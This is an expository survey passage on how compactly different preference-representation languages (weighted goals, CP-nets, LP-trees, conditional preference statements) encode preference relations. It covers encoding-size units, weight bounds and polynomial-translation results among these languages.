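- p ∧ q, p ∧ r and q ∧ r, each with weight 1;
- p ∧ q ∧ r, with weight −2.

Someone who has all three goods gets 2 + 3 − 2 = 3.

Restricting the formulas or the weights produces smaller languages. In *Expressive Power of Weighted Propositional Formulas for Cardinal Preference Modelling*, Chevaleyre, Endriss and Lang (2006) determined which utility functions many of these languages can express. In the table below, an outcome is the set of goods someone has.

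| Goals | Weights | Utility functions |
|---|---|---|
| single goods and their negations | any | all additive functions |
| "and" of at most k goods | any | all sums of tables over at most k goods each |
| "and" of any number of goods | any | all functions |
| any formulas | positive | all functions that are never negative |
| formulas without "not", except those that are always true | positive | all functions that are 0 for no goods and never fall when a good is added |
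| "or" of goods | positive | only functions that also have diminishing returns |

Suppose a book is worth 2 to someone, a bicycle 5 and both together 6. Adding a good never lowers the value, so positive weights and formulas without "not" are enough to encode these preferences. One such encoding gives "book or bicycle" weight 2, "bicycle" weight 3 and "book and bicycle" weight 1.

Goals that join goods only with "and" can express every utility function, and each function in exactly one way. The weight of the goal for a set X is

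w(X) = the sum of (−1)^(|X| − |Y|) × u(Y) over all subsets Y of X.

For the dinner scores 3, 2, 1 and 0, with meat and red wine as the "goods", this gives weight 1 to the goal that is always true, 1 to meat, −1 to red wine and 2 to meat with red wine. These four goals replace the two in the penalty table because ↔ is not available. For some functions the difference is exponential, as a later section shows.

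### What the numbers add to the ranking

Fargier and Mengin distinguish models that rank outcomes by a numerical function from ordinal models, which describe only the order. The numbers contain more information than the order. There are 75 ways to rank four dinners if ties are allowed, but infinitely many utility functions on them.

The extra information matters when there is risk. The scores 3, 2, 1, 0 and 10, 9, 8, 0 give the same ranking of mr, mw, fw and fr. Suppose the guest can have fw for certain or toss a coin for mr or fr. With the first set of scores, the coin toss is better, since its average is 1.5 and fw scores only 1. With the second, fw is better, since it scores 8 and the average is 5. Braziunas and Boutilier explain that if a function describes preferences over such gambles, one can only add a constant to it or multiply it by a positive number without changing those preferences.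 The preference test uses only the ranking, so for that test one can change the numbers in any way that keeps their order.

A program that needs only the ranking can therefore look for a function with a short description. Suppose the guest with 20 wishes assigns utility k to a dinner that grants k of them. Twenty goals of weight 1, one for each wish, encode this function. A utility of 2^k gives the same ranking. But if goals may join wishes only with "and", the unique encoding of 2^k has 1,048,576 goals of weight 1, one for each set of wishes. These goals encode 2^k because a dinner that grants k wishes satisfies exactly 2^k of them.

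Bigot and colleagues use this freedom to learn GAI tables from a person's choices. They treat every possible table entry as an unknown number and turn each observed preference into an inequality between two sums of entries. A linear programming solver then finds numbers that satisfy all the inequalities, if such numbers exist. With 20 binary features and tables over at most two features each, there are 800 unknowns. They also propose adjusting the linear program to favour small sets of tables.

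No choice of numbers can represent incomparable outcomes. Giving mr and fw the value 1 and mw and fr the value 0 respects both preferences of the second guest. But it also makes mr equal to fw and mw equal to fr, and it ranks mr above fr and fw above mw. The guest expressed none of these four comparisons.

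## What exactly is counted when encoding size is measured?

The natural units of size are rows for a CP-net, nodes for an LP-tree, goals for a goal base and numbers for a utility function. Which of two encodings is shorter can depend on the unit used. In Gimenez and Mengin's example with features A, B and C, the conditionally acyclic CP-net has fewer nodes than the matching LP-tree, but more rows unless a single row may cover several cases.

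| Unit | CP-net | LP-tree |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 3 | 5 |
| Table rows, one for each combination of values | 9 | 7 |
| Table rows, if one row may cover several combinations | 5 | 7 |

The tree also does slightly more, since it ranks all 28 pairs of outcomes and the net ranks 25.

Bits are the natural common unit because computers store bits and the counting argument sets its limits in bits. However, the number of bits depends on the format. When Lukasiewicz and Malizia count the bits of a CP-net, they assume its tables are written out in full and use logical conditions only as shorthand in the paper. This choice makes little difference for the nets in their hardness proofs, where no feature has more than three parents and no table has more than eight rows. With more parents, full tables can take far more bits than logical conditions.

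### Tables, formulas and abbreviations

Suppose a guest chooses between cake and fruit, and the preference flips whenever any one of ten other features changes. The guest prefers cake if an even number of the ten have the value 1, and fruit if an odd number do. This is a parity condition. The table needs 2^10 = 1,024 rows, and no row can cover several combinations by ignoring a parent, because every parent always matters. Yet the formula

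p₁ ↔ p₂ ↔ … ↔ p₁₀

is true exactly when an even number of the ten are 1. It has 19 symbols. With 20 features and a few connectives there are fewer than 32 different symbols, so each takes five bits and the formula takes 95.

The saving depends on having the connective ↔. With only "and", "or" and "not", one can still split the ten parents into two groups of five and combine their parities with the pattern "(a or b) and not (a and b)". But this pattern contains each half twice, so the number of copies doubles each time the groups are split again. Features appear 112 times in the resulting formula, which takes about 1,300 bits, more than the table. A formula restricted to an "or" of "and"s is longer still, because it needs a separate term for each of the 512 even combinations.

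An encoding can avoid this kind of repetition by storing each part once. In a circuit, several gates can read the same intermediate result. In formulas, new variables can serve as abbreviations, which Coste-Marquis and colleagues compare to macros. The goal base defines y as equivalent to some formula F, then uses y wherever F would occur. For parity, y₁ stands for the parity of p₁ and p₂, y₂ for the parity of y₁ and p₃, and so on. There are nine definitions of ten symbols each, which take 540 bits at six bits per symbol.

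| Format | 10 parents | 19 parents |
|---|---|---|
| Table | 1,024 bits | 524,288 bits |
| Formula with ↔ | 95 | 185 |
| Formula with "and", "or", "not" | about 1,300 | about 4,700 |
| The same with abbreviations | 540 | 1,080 |
| "Or" of "and"s | about 64,000 | about 62 million |

Abbreviations add variables to an encoding. Nine new variables bring 20 features to 29 variables, and a program has to ignore every assignment that violates a definition. But the new variables also allow some translations between languages that are impossible without them.

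Parity is an unusually favourable case for formulas. Ten parents allow 2^1,024 different tables, so by the counting argument nearly all of them need about 1,024 bits in any notation. Formulas shorten the tables that have a pattern, and the choice of connectives determines which patterns have short formulas.

### Weights in binary and in unary

The measured size also depends on how numbers are written. The powers-of-two weights that rank all outcomes of 20 features without ties have 1, 2, 3, …, 20 binary digits, or 210 bits in total. In unary, where each number is written as that many strokes, the weights take 1,048,575 strokes, one fewer than the number of outcomes.

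Measuring weights in unary is right for a language without weights, where a goal of weight 5 has to be written five times. Circuit theorists also use repetition this way, as in *Addition is exponentially harder than counting for shallow monotone circuits* (2015), where repeated inputs turn a weighted vote into an unweighted one whose size is the sum of the weights.

The price of each notation depends on how large the weights have to be. Most of what we know about this comes from research on threshold functions, which add up the weights of the true inputs and answer "yes" if the total reaches a fixed threshold. "Does this dinner score at least 10?" is such a function. Håstad, in *On the size of weights for threshold gates*, gives a proof of an upper bound that goes back to Muroga: for n inputs, whole-number weights of at most 2^(−n) × (n + 1)^((n+1)/2) are always enough. For 20 inputs this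 is about 73 million, or 27 bits per weight. The proof goes as follows:

1. Consider all weighted sums that give the right answers and stay at least 1 away from the threshold on every input. Choose one that is exactly 1 away on as many inputs as possible.
2. Those inputs determine the weights completely. If they left any freedom, one could shift the weights until another input was exactly 1 away, which contradicts the choice.
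3. The weights therefore solve a system of linear equations whose coefficients are all 1 or −1. Each weight is a ratio of two determinants, and a standard inequality limits the size of a determinant with n + 1 rows to (n + 1)^((n+1)/2).
4. Multiplying by the common denominator makes all the weights whole numbers. Every such determinant is divisible by 2^n, and cancelling that factor gives the bound.

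The preference test compares two scores, so each goal adds its weight to the difference, subtracts it or contributes nothing. The same argument, with coefficients 1, 0 and −1, shows that any ranking that N weighted goals produce can also be produced with whole-number weights of at most N^(N/2). Each weight then needs at most about N × log2(N) / 2 bits, whatever the formulas are. For 20 goals the bound is 20^10, which takes 44 bits. If the weights are kept within this bound and written in binary, counting goals and counting bits differ by at most a polynomial factor. In unary the gap can be exponential.

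The upper bound is close to the best possible. Researchers knew it by 1961 but took more than thirty years to find a matching lower bound (Diakonikolas and Servedio, 2009, *Improved Approximation of Linear Threshold Functions*). Deciding which of two binary numbers is larger already requires weights of about 2^(n/2). Håstad constructed a function that needs weights of about 2^((n log n)/2 − n) when n is a power of 2. The exact bound includes a further factor that matters for small n. It gives no useful guarantee for 32 inputs, but for 64 it guarantees weights above 4 × 10^16, which take at least 56 bits, compared with an upper bound of 132 bits.

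Such functions may be rare. Håstad observes that if one draws the weights at random, a number of bits proportional to n is enough for each with very high probability. Diakonikolas and Servedio also prove that if the function may be wrong on a share ε of all inputs, weights of n^(3/2) times a factor that depends only on ε suffice, so very long weights are needed only to get the last few answers right.

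When goals may combine several features, the weights can be far larger. *Lower Bound on Weights of Large Degree Threshold Functions* (Podolskii, 2012) studies sums whose terms are products of inputs, such as "fish and white wine and lemon", and shows that some functions of n inputs need weights of size 2^(c × 2^(2n/5)) for some constant c. These weights have exponentially many digits even in binary. This is consistent with the polynomial relation between goals and bits, because these functions also need exponentially many of the 2^n possible products.

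Unary weights increase encoding size much less in a richer language. Goldmann, Håstad and Razborov show in *Majority Gates vs. General Weighted Threshold Gates* that two layers of unweighted votes, with the second voting on the results of the first, can replace one weighted vote with only a polynomial increase in size. This fails without negation. Hofmeister proved, as cited in *Addition is exponentially harder than counting*, that two such layers without negation need exponential size to decide whether two binary numbers add up to at least a given power of 2.

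### Points on a map

Spatial models of preference also rely on numbers. They place voters and candidates as points on a line, in a plane or in a space with more dimensions, and assume that each voter prefers nearer candidates. For 100 voters and 20 candidates in the plane, 240 coordinates replace 100 rankings of 62 bits each. This encoding looks compact if we count numbers.

Peters (2016), in *Recognising Multidimensional Euclidean Preferences*, counts bits. Each coordinate is a fraction, and its size is the number of binary digits in the numerator and denominator plus a sign bit for each, so 3/4 takes seven bits. On a line, polynomially many bits are always enough. In any fixed number of dimensions from two up, exponentially many bits are always enough, and some sets of rankings need exponentially many however the points are placed.

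The proof uses 2k candidates in k pairs. All voters rank the first pair above the second, the second above the third, and so on. They differ only in which candidate of each pair they prefer, so each voter's ranking fits in k bits. On the map, a voter who prefers a to b must be on a's side of the line halfway between the two points, so the rankings determine which side of each of the k lines a voter is on. Other mathematicians had already constructed arrangements of lines that can only be drawn with a doubly exponential ratio between the largest and smallest distances, and a number of that size has exponentially many digits.

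Weights avoid this problem because they only have to satisfy linear inequalities with small coefficients, which have solutions of polynomial length. The one-dimensional case also reduces to such inequalities. In the plane, however, distances involve squares, and quadratic inequalities can force one number to be at least the square of another. Starting from 2, squaring k times gives 2^(2^k).

The exponential length comes from the coordinates, not the preferences, which the plain list of rankings records briefly. Peters points out that the result does not rule out some other short proof that a suitable map exists. However, deciding whether a map exists is complete for ∃ℝ, the class of problems that reduce to asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. If such short proofs existed in all cases, ∃ℝ would equal NP, which most researchers do not expect.

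### The given encoding or the smallest one

Most relations have many encodings in the same language, so we also have to decide which one to measure. We normally measure an algorithm's running time relative to the length of the encoding it receives, including any redundancy. If someone lists ten irrelevant parents for the wine, the table has 1,024 rows that all give the same preference, and an algorithm that takes time proportional to the number of rows counts as fast even though one row would be enough.

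The length of the smallest equivalent encoding depends only on the relation and the language. For acyclic CP-nets with full tables, the smallest encoding is easy to find by deleting parents whose values don't affect their child's preferences. For formulas, deciding whether some formula of at most k symbols agrees with a given one under every assignment is in Σ₂ᴾ. When the formulas are an "or" of "and"s, this problem is complete for that class.

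Even checking a proposed replacement can be hard, because deciding whether two formulas agree under every assignment is co-NP-complete. Fargier, Mengel and Mengin (2024) therefore treat equivalence as a separate question when they compare languages of conditional preference statements in *An extended knowledge compilation map*.

If the input is the full relation instead of an encoding, the search for a small circuit drops to NP, because a program can check a proposed circuit against every pair of outcomes in time polynomial in the input length. But the full relation is exponentially long in the number of features, so the lower complexity class does not mean less work.

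### The shortest program

Every language for encoding preferences restricts which patterns an encoding can exploit. Without such a restriction, the size of a relation is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that takes two outcomes and determines whether the first is preferred. The choice of programming language changes this length by at most a constant, because a program written in one language can run in another with an interpreter added.

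No algorithm can compute the length of the shortest program for every relation. Suppose a program of c bits could. A slightly longer program could then go through all rankings over one feature, then over two features and so on, stop at the first whose shortest program has more than a million bits, and use that ranking to answer comparisons. If c is well below a million, this program is itself shorter than a million bits, which contradicts the choice of ranking. If c is larger, we can replace the million with a larger number, which takes only a few more bits to write down.

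A short program can also be too slow to use. One example involves the alphabetically first ranking of the outcomes of 20 features that no circuit with at most 400,000 gates computes. Such a ranking exists because a circuit of that size takes at most 16 million bits to describe, while some rankings need 19.5 million. A program of a few pages can find the ranking by trying every circuit on every pair of outcomes, but there are up to 2^16,000,000 circuits to try. The ranking is therefore one of the simplest when measured by program length, even though every circuit that computes it has more than 400,000 gates.

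Encoding size is therefore informative only if the running time of the preference test is also limited, as it is in the definition of a P-representation. Leonid Levin's measure instead accounts for time by adding the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps to the length of the program. For the program just described, this adds at least 16 million bits, which brings the total close to the 21 million bits of a sorted list. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, Levin's measure is computable, because a program that contains the list limits how long the search has to run.

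### Measuring a whole class

The encoded size of a single relation depends on the language, since a designer can always reserve a one-bit message for that relation. Qiu, Weinberg and Zhang (2025), in *The Communication Complexity of Combinatorial Auctions with Additional Succinct Bidders*, make this point about valuations, which assign a value to every bundle of m items in an auction. They therefore apply the term "succinct" to classes of valuations, and call a class succinct if it has at most 2^poly(m) members, where poly(m) is some polynomial in m. A bidder can then identify any valuation in the class by its number in an agreed list, using polynomially many bits.

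A standard example is the single-minded bidder, who wants one set of items and values every bundle containing it at the same amount. With 20 items and whole-number values below 1,024, there are 2^30 possible pairs of set and value, so 30 bits identify one. Without a limit on the precision of the values, there would be infinitely many valuations.

The same count applies to preference relations. For 20 binary features, identifying one member of a class takes the following number of bits.

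| Class | Bits |
|---|---|
| Lexicographic orders with a fixed order of importance and fixed preferred values | 82 |
| CP-nets with at most three parents per feature | 143 to 460 |
| Rankings, with ties, from one weight per feature | at most 900 |
| All acyclic CP-nets | at least 1,048,575 |
| All LP-trees with one feature per node | about 1.8 million |
| All rankings | about 19.5 million |

The figures in the first three rows grow polynomially with the number of features, and the others grow exponentially. The VC dimension, which Alanazi and colleagues calculated for CP-nets, is a related measure of a class. It never exceeds the number of bits needed to identify a member of the class.

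Counting the members of a class can suggest a very different encoding size from measuring a particular format. Consider the sets of rankings that fit a map in the plane, where each voter ranks nearer candidates higher. There are at most (m!)^v ways for v voters to rank m candidates, so polynomially many bits are enough to identify each set by its position in a list. This makes the class succinct, although writing down the coordinates of a map may take exponentially many bits.

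The count ignores the time it takes to recover a relation from its number. That is reasonable for Qiu and colleagues, who measure only how many bits the bidders exchange. But even by this measure, bidders with short descriptions can make it harder to guarantee a high total value. If no bidder values two bundles together at more than the sum of their separate values, a known protocol with polynomial communication guarantees at least half of the highest possible total value. Qiu and colleagues prove that once there are many such bidders and enough single-minded ones join them, no protocol with polynomial communication can guarantee noticeably more than a third.

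### Description length as a guide to learning

Size can also help to choose between encodings of different relations. When a program learns someone's preferences from past choices, a larger network usually fits the data better, but part of the improvement may be due to chance. Under the minimum description length principle, the best model is the one that minimizes the sum of its own length and the length of the data when compressed using the model.

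A restaurant might receive 100 orders: 50 of meat with red wine, 5 of meat with white, 40 of fish with white and 5 of fish with red. A program can store each order as Gimenez and Mengin stored cars, by listing only where it differs from the network's best values.

- Without an arrow from dish to wine, the best values are meat and red. The data contain 45 exceptions for the dish and 45 for the wine, which take about 99 bits each in an ideal code. The network itself takes 4 bits, one for each of its two rows and two possible arrows. The total is about 203 bits.
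- With the arrow, only 10 orders have an unexpected wine, and recording them takes 47 bits. The network takes 5 bits because the wine table has a second row. The total is about 151 bits.

The arrow takes one bit to encode and saves 52, so it is included under the principle. An arrow from an irrelevant feature would take a few bits and save almost nothing.

Researchers first used this method for Bayesian networks, which represent probabilities by a graph with tables. In *Learning Bayesian Networks with Local Structure* (2013), each entry in a list of parents takes log n bits, where n is the number of variables. The tables usually take more bits than the lists because each probability in them takes several bits. *Using Causal Information and Local Measures to Learn Bayesian Networks* (2013) notes that the method therefore favours networks whose nodes have few parents.

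In *Learning Conditional Preference Networks*, Gimenez and Mengin (2024) apply the principle to CP-nets, test it on a car maker's sales history, and prove that the learning task is NP-complete.

The unit of size affects which preferences a program will find. Suppose customers' choice of dessert follows the parity of ten other features. Including this dependence saves at most about one bit per order when encoding the dessert. If the program has to encode the condition as a full table, it needs more than 1,000 orders before the dependence is worth including, but about 100 are enough if it can use a formula with ↔.

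## How is one language shown to be more compact than another?

A CP-net without arrows describes the guest with 20 wishes in 20 bits, while an LP-tree takes 82. These sizes don't show that CP-nets are more compact, because the two encodings describe different relations. To compare two languages, we need to compare the sizes of their encodings of the same relation, and do so for every relation, not only a convenient one.

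### Expressing more or taking less space

Fargier and Mengin call one language at least as expressive as another if it can represent every relation that the other can, however long the encoding. Compactness depends on the length of the encodings, so equally expressive languages can differ in compactness. For example, conditional preference statements and explicit listing can both represent every preorder, but a single statement can replace billions of listed pairs.

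Compactness can also be confused with expressiveness. Sorted lists can represent only rankings, while matrices can represent any strict order, including those with incomparable outcomes. Every list can be converted to a matrix that is at most polynomially longer, but some matrices have no equivalent list. A careless definition would therefore call matrices strictly more compact, although a ranking takes far fewer bits as a list than as a matrix.

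### Three definitions

Coste-Marquis and colleagues compare languages by whether a polynomial-size translation exists between them. Language B is at least as compact as language A if there is a polynomial p such that every encoding of length s in A has an equivalent in B of length at most p(s). Two encodings are equivalent if they agree on every pair of outcomes. In research on logical inference, it is often enough to preserve the set of best outcomes, so a single formula that describes this set can replace a whole goal base. For preferences, this replacement works only if the relation has just two levels.

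Because the definition allows polynomial growth in size, changing the file format or the unit of size rarely affects the result, and if A translates into B and B into C, then A translates into C. But the definition also ignores differences that matter in practice. A language that squares the length of every encoding counts as equally compact, even if it turns 460 bits into 211,600.

Lukasiewicz and Malizia also require that the translation be computable in polynomial time. They note that Lang and Xia's definition limits only its length. The difference matters when a short equivalent exists but is hard to find. Suppose one language stores a formula φ. If φ is satisfiable, the guest prefers meat to fish, all else being equal, and if it isn't, the guest has no preferences. Another language stores the same information as one bit. Every formula then has a one-bit translation, but computing that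 bit means deciding whether φ is satisfiable, and no polynomial-time algorithm is known for that.

Which definition to use depends on the purpose. For storage, only the length matters. Lukasiewicz and Malizia want to carry their hardness results over from CP-nets to other languages, so the translation must be fast enough to use in a reduction. They prove that comparing two outcomes is NP-hard even for acyclic binary CP-nets with at most three parents per feature. If a program could translate these nets in polynomial time into a scheme with a polynomial-time preference test, P would equal NP. The existence of a short translation doesn't support this conclusion, since finding it could take exponential time.

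Fargier and Mengin use the length-only definition for "at least as compact" but refine "strictly more compact", because their languages differ in expressiveness. For L to be strictly more compact than L′, two conditions must hold:

- L is at least as compact as L′.
- For every polynomial p, some encoding φ in L has equivalents in L′, and all of them are longer than p(|φ|).

The second condition applies only to relations that both languages can express. For matrices and lists, these are the rankings, which lists encode in less space, so matrices are not strictly more compact than lists. Fargier and Mengin call the gap exponential, but their definition only requires it to outgrow every polynomial, so a gap such as s^(log s) would also qualify. The gaps in their paper's examples are all exponential.

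### Writing the translation down

One can prove that a short translation exists by giving one. For example, best-out, which judges an outcome by its most important violated goal, can be translated into penalties. Suppose the goals have ranks 1 to q, with 1 the most important, and let Hⱼ be the conjunction of all goals with rank j or smaller. An outcome whose most important violated goal has rank r violates Hᵣ through H_q and satisfies the rest. If each H has weight 1, the outcome's penalty is q − r + 1, so a larger r means a smaller penalty, as best-out requires. Each original goal appears at most q times, so the length grows by at most a factor of about q.

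Translating penalties into distances takes a trick, because distances distinguish near misses from complete failures. We can replace each goal G by two goals with the same weight:

- G, or an even number of features are true;
- G, or an odd number of features are true.

An outcome that satisfies G satisfies both. An outcome that violates G satisfies exactly one, and changing any single feature makes it satisfy the other. The two distances therefore add up to 1 for every outcome that violates G, however far it is from G. For the goal "meat and red wine", the dinners mw, fr and fw now all have a total distance of 1, which matches their penalty.

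### A relation that is short in one language and long in another

Proving that no short translation exists is harder than presenting one, because the proof has to rule out every short encoding. The simplest method is to find a relation with a short encoding in one language and work out the length of its shortest encoding in the other.

Coste-Marquis and colleagues use a tie-free ranking of all 2^n outcomes. Penalties, distances, leximin and discrimin can each encode such a ranking with n goals, for example with weights 1, 2, 4 and so on, but best-out needs at least 2^n − 1 goals. The same lower bound applies to System Z, which turns wishes of the form "if C, ideally G" into a best-out ranking.

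In their next example, each outcome is exactly as good as its opposite, which reverses every feature, and incomparable to all other outcomes. With 20 features, discrimin can encode this with 38 goals of equal rank. For each feature after the first, one goal requires it to agree with the first feature and another requires it to differ. Opposite outcomes satisfy the same goals, so they tie. Any other two outcomes each satisfy a goal that the other violates, so they are incomparable.

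The same paper also studies a language of *ceteris paribus* statements. A statement has the form "if C, G rather than G′, with only the features in V allowed to change", and in a variant G and G′ are equally good. It links every outcome that satisfies C and G but not G′ to every outcome that satisfies C and G′ but not G, provided that they agree outside V. No third outcome is comparable with an outcome α or its opposite, so a single statement must link the two directly, and it must allow all 20 features to change. If that statement also linked an outcome β from another pair to its opposite, it would link α to the opposite of β, but those two are incomparable. Each of the 524,288 pairs of opposites therefore needs its own statement.

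Comparing two outcomes is PSPACE-hard for these statements and takes polynomial time with discrimin, but the discrimin encodings are exponentially shorter here. A language with a harder comparison test is therefore not always more compact.

### Lower bounds for circuits

The guest with 20 equally important wishes ranks dinners by how many wishes they grant, which gives 21 levels. Penalties encode this ranking with 20 goals of weight 1. The *ceteris paribus* encoding takes 20 statements that having a wish granted is better than not, and 190 statements, one for each pair of wishes, that the two are interchangeable.

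Discrimin cannot express this ranking compactly if its goals have to be in conjunctive normal form (CNF), meaning an "and" of "or"s. If a dinner δ grants exactly ten wishes, another dinner beats it by granting more than half, so comparing dinners with δ computes the majority function. Under discrimin, a dinner α beats δ if α satisfies some goal that δ does not, and also satisfies every goal of priority equal to or higher than that one that δ satisfies. For a fixed δ, this condition is an "or" of CNF formulas. A small goal base would therefore give a small circuit for majority with only three layers of gates, but circuit theorists proved in the 1980s that no polynomial-size circuits with a fixed number of layers compute majority.

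Written as one CNF formula, the goal "more than half of the 20 wishes are granted" takes 184,756 clauses. There is one clause for each set of ten wishes, requiring that at least one wish in the set is granted. Without the restriction to CNF, a circuit of about a hundred gates can express the same goal by counting the granted wishes. Coste-Marquis and colleagues mark results of this kind as a "weak no". These results require no unproved assumption, but they hold only for goals written in CNF.

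### Assuming that the polynomial hierarchy does not collapse

Testing which of two outcomes is preferred is harder under the distance rule than under penalties. Coste-Marquis and colleagues point out that this doesn't by itself rule out a short translation, because all the difficulty could lie in finding it. They therefore use compilability classes, which measure how hard a problem remains after unlimited preprocessing of one part of the input. Here that part is the goal base, and the two outcomes are given later.

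Such a proof needs one fixed goal base that makes the comparison hard when only the outcomes vary. A base with a single goal shows how this can work for distances. With 20 variables, there are 9,120 possible clauses made of three different variables or their negations. Each clause gets a feature that is true if the clause is switched on, and each variable gets a pair of features, pᵢ and qᵢ. The goal requires that pᵢ and qᵢ differ for every i, and that the p's satisfy every clause that is switched on.

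A formula φ can be represented by an outcome in which its clauses are switched on and all the p's and q's are false. Satisfying the goal from this outcome takes at least 20 changes, one for each pair. Twenty are enough exactly when φ is satisfiable, because otherwise at least one clause must also be switched off. The outcome with no clauses switched on needs exactly 20 changes, so the two outcomes tie if φ is satisfiable, and otherwise φ's outcome is worse.

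Suppose that distances had a polynomial-size translation into penalties. Then for every number of variables n there would be one short penalty base, and a program given that base could test any such formula by comparing two sums. The argument works even if nobody knows how to find these bases. By a theorem of Karp and Lipton from 1980, if one short string for each input length makes satisfiability easy, the polynomial hierarchy collapses to its second level. Most researchers think that the hierarchy does not collapse, so the result is a "conditional no". In another respect it is stronger than a weak no, because it holds for all formulas and even if the translation may also rewrite the outcomes.

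### The table of 2004

Coste-Marquis and colleagues apply these methods to eight languages. Seven were described earlier: penalties, distances, best-out, leximin, discrimin, System Z and *ceteris paribus* statements. The eighth is a cautious reading of wishes of the form "if C, ideally G". It ranks α at least as high as β only if every ranking (with ties) that fits all the wishes does so, whereas System Z selects one of these rankings.

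Each cell in the table below shows whether, according to the paper, the row's language has a polynomial-size translation into the column's language.

| From | Penalties | Distances | Best-out | Leximin | Discrimin | Cautious | System Z | *Ceteris paribus* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties | yes | yes | no | ? | weak no | no | no | no |
| Distances | cond. no | yes | no | cond. no | weak and cond. no | no | no | ? |
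| Best-out | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Leximin | yes | yes | no | yes | weak no | no | no | no |
| Discrimin | no (E) | no (E) | no (E) | no (E) | yes | no | no (E) | no |
| Cautious | no (E) | no (E) | no (E) | no (E) | ? | yes | no (E) | ? |
| System Z | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| *Ceteris paribus* | no (E) | no (E) | no (E) | no (E) | weak no | no | no (E) | yes |

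The mark (E) indicates a difference in expressiveness, where the source language can express incomparable outcomes but the target covers only complete preorders. It appears in 15 of the 56 off-diagonal cells. Those 15 cells give no information about length.

Coste-Marquis and colleagues conclude that no language is the most compact, since for each one there is another that has no short translation into it. Best-out and System Z are the least compact, as they have short translations into every language except the cautious one. The results for leximin also apply to qualitative choice logic, whose formulas can express "A, or failing that B", because each has a short translation into the other.

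The paper leaves CP-nets out of the table but notes that a program can rewrite a binary CP-net as *ceteris paribus* statements in linear time. The reverse is not always possible, because CP-nets cannot express every preorder.

### The four open cells

Each question mark in the table can be replaced with an answer.

Distances have no short translation into *ceteris paribus* statements, because penalties have a short translation into distances but, according to the table, none into statements. A direct example uses 19 goals of the form "feature i agrees with feature 1", with weights 1, 2, 4 and so on. Under both rules, these goals rank the 524,288 pairs of opposite outcomes, with a tie inside each pair. A single statement that produced the ties in two pairs would also make those pairs tie with each other, so every pair needs its own statement.

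Penalties do have a short translation into leximin if goals may be any formulas. The translation writes the penalty in binary and includes, for each digit, a goal that is satisfied when that digit is 0. The leading digit's goal gets rank 1, the next rank 2, and so on. Leximin then compares two penalties digit by digit from the left and prefers the smaller one. Each digit has a formula of polynomial length because circuits of logarithmic depth can add many numbers, and a circuit that shallow expands into a polynomial-size formula.

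Since no two of these goals share a rank, the same base also works for discrimin. For the guest with 20 equal wishes, the number of violated wishes has five binary digits, so five goals are enough. The last goal is that an even number of wishes are violated, which has a short formula with ↔ but needs 524,288 clauses in CNF. The weak no from penalties to discrimin and the one from leximin to discrimin are therefore due entirely to the restriction to CNF.

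The weak no from *ceteris paribus* statements to discrimin has a different proof. A polynomial number of statements can describe the steps of a machine with limited memory, so that one outcome is preferred to another exactly when the machine gets from one state to the other. The base is fixed and only the outcomes vary, so a short translation for unrestricted formulas would again make the polynomial hierarchy collapse.

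The remaining two cells concern the cautious reading, which has short translations into both discrimin and *ceteris paribus* statements. Suppose at least one ranking fits all k wishes. For each wish, we pick one of the best outcomes in that ranking that meet its condition. Any outcome we did not pick can move to the bottom without violating a wish, because the picked outcomes stay in place. An outcome that can be at the bottom beats nothing, so at most k outcomes beat anything.

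If α is one of these k outcomes, the outcomes it beats can be found by ranking all the others from the top down, each as early as the wishes allow. An outcome that violates a wish can be placed only below one that fulfils it. The outcomes left over each violate a wish that no placed outcome fulfils, so they cannot be placed until α is. These are exactly the outcomes α beats, and the formula "violates at least one of these wishes" describes them. This gives at most k statements of the form "α rather than any of these, whatever the other features". For discrimin, at most k + 2n goals of equal rank are enough.

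These translations are short but not always easy to compute. For example, suppose the only wish is "ideally, either φ and music, or every feature is false". The all-false outcome beats every other outcome if φ is unsatisfiable, and beats none if φ is satisfiable. Comparing two outcomes with discrimin takes polynomial time, so a polynomial-time translation into discrimin would decide satisfiability in polynomial time. The answer for this cell is therefore "yes" under the definition that Coste-Marquis and colleagues use, but "no" under the definition of Lukasiewicz and Malizia, unless P equals NP.

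Even with these changes, no language is the most compact. But if goals may be any formulas, only the comparisons with distances and *ceteris paribus* statements show that discrimin is not the most compact, and this result depends on the assumption that the hierarchy does not collapse.

### What new variables change

The table covers only translations that use the same variables as the original. Coste-Marquis and colleagues also consider translations that add variables as abbreviations. With such a translation, α is at least as good as β if both can be extended with values for the new variables so that the new goal base ranks the extended α at least as high as the extended β.

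If new variables are allowed, short translations exist from leximin to discrimin, and from both of these to *ceteris paribus* statements. Without new variables, the table lists a weak "no" for one of the three translations and a plain "no" for the other two.

The relation that links only opposite outcomes shows why. It can be encoded with new variables y₂ to y₂₀, where yᵢ is true when feature i has the same value as feature 1. Two different outcomes have the same y values exactly when they are opposite. One statement is then enough: "feature 1 true and feature 1 false are equally good, with the original features allowed to change and the y's held fixed". This statement and the 19 short definitions of the y's replace 524,288 statements. The abbreviations do more than shorten formulas, because "all else being equal" now covers the new variables too.

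The extended test could require a search, because it depends on whether suitable values exist. A stricter kind of translation avoids this by requiring the new values to be computable from the old ones in polynomial time, as the y's are. New variables of this kind do not affect the conditional results. In the argument about distances, a program would first compute the new values and then compare the two penalties, so the hierarchy would still collapse.

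### Conditional statements, CP-nets and trees

Fargier and Mengin study how each part of the conditional statement α | V : w ≥ w′ contributes to compactness. They measure length as the number of symbols in the condition, plus the number of free features, plus twice the number of swapped features. For each result, they give a relation whose encoding becomes long when one part of the statement is restricted.

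A preference language may allow arbitrary formulas as conditions, or only lists of values joined by "and". Suppose there are ten pairs of features xᵢ, yᵢ and one more feature, z. False is better for every x and y, and true is better for z exactly when at least one feature in each pair is true. With arbitrary formulas, these preferences take 22 statements. With lists of values, it takes 1,024 statements just to say when true is better for z, one for each way of choosing one feature from every pair. In general, n pairs take 2n + 2 statements with arbitrary formulas and more than 2^n with lists.

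Free features save even more. With them, "meat rather than fish, whatever the other 19 features" is a single statement. Without them, a statement has to fix both values of every feature that changes, so we need a separate statement for each set of other features that change along with the dish, and for each combination of their values. The total is 3^19, or about 1.16 billion. None of these statements can be left out, because the relation contains no chains from which it could be derived.

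Fargier and Mengin state the result about free features for a range of languages, including those whose statements swap only one feature. Their example doesn't establish the result in that last case. Without free features, such statements cannot express the relation at all, so the example shows a loss of expressiveness instead.

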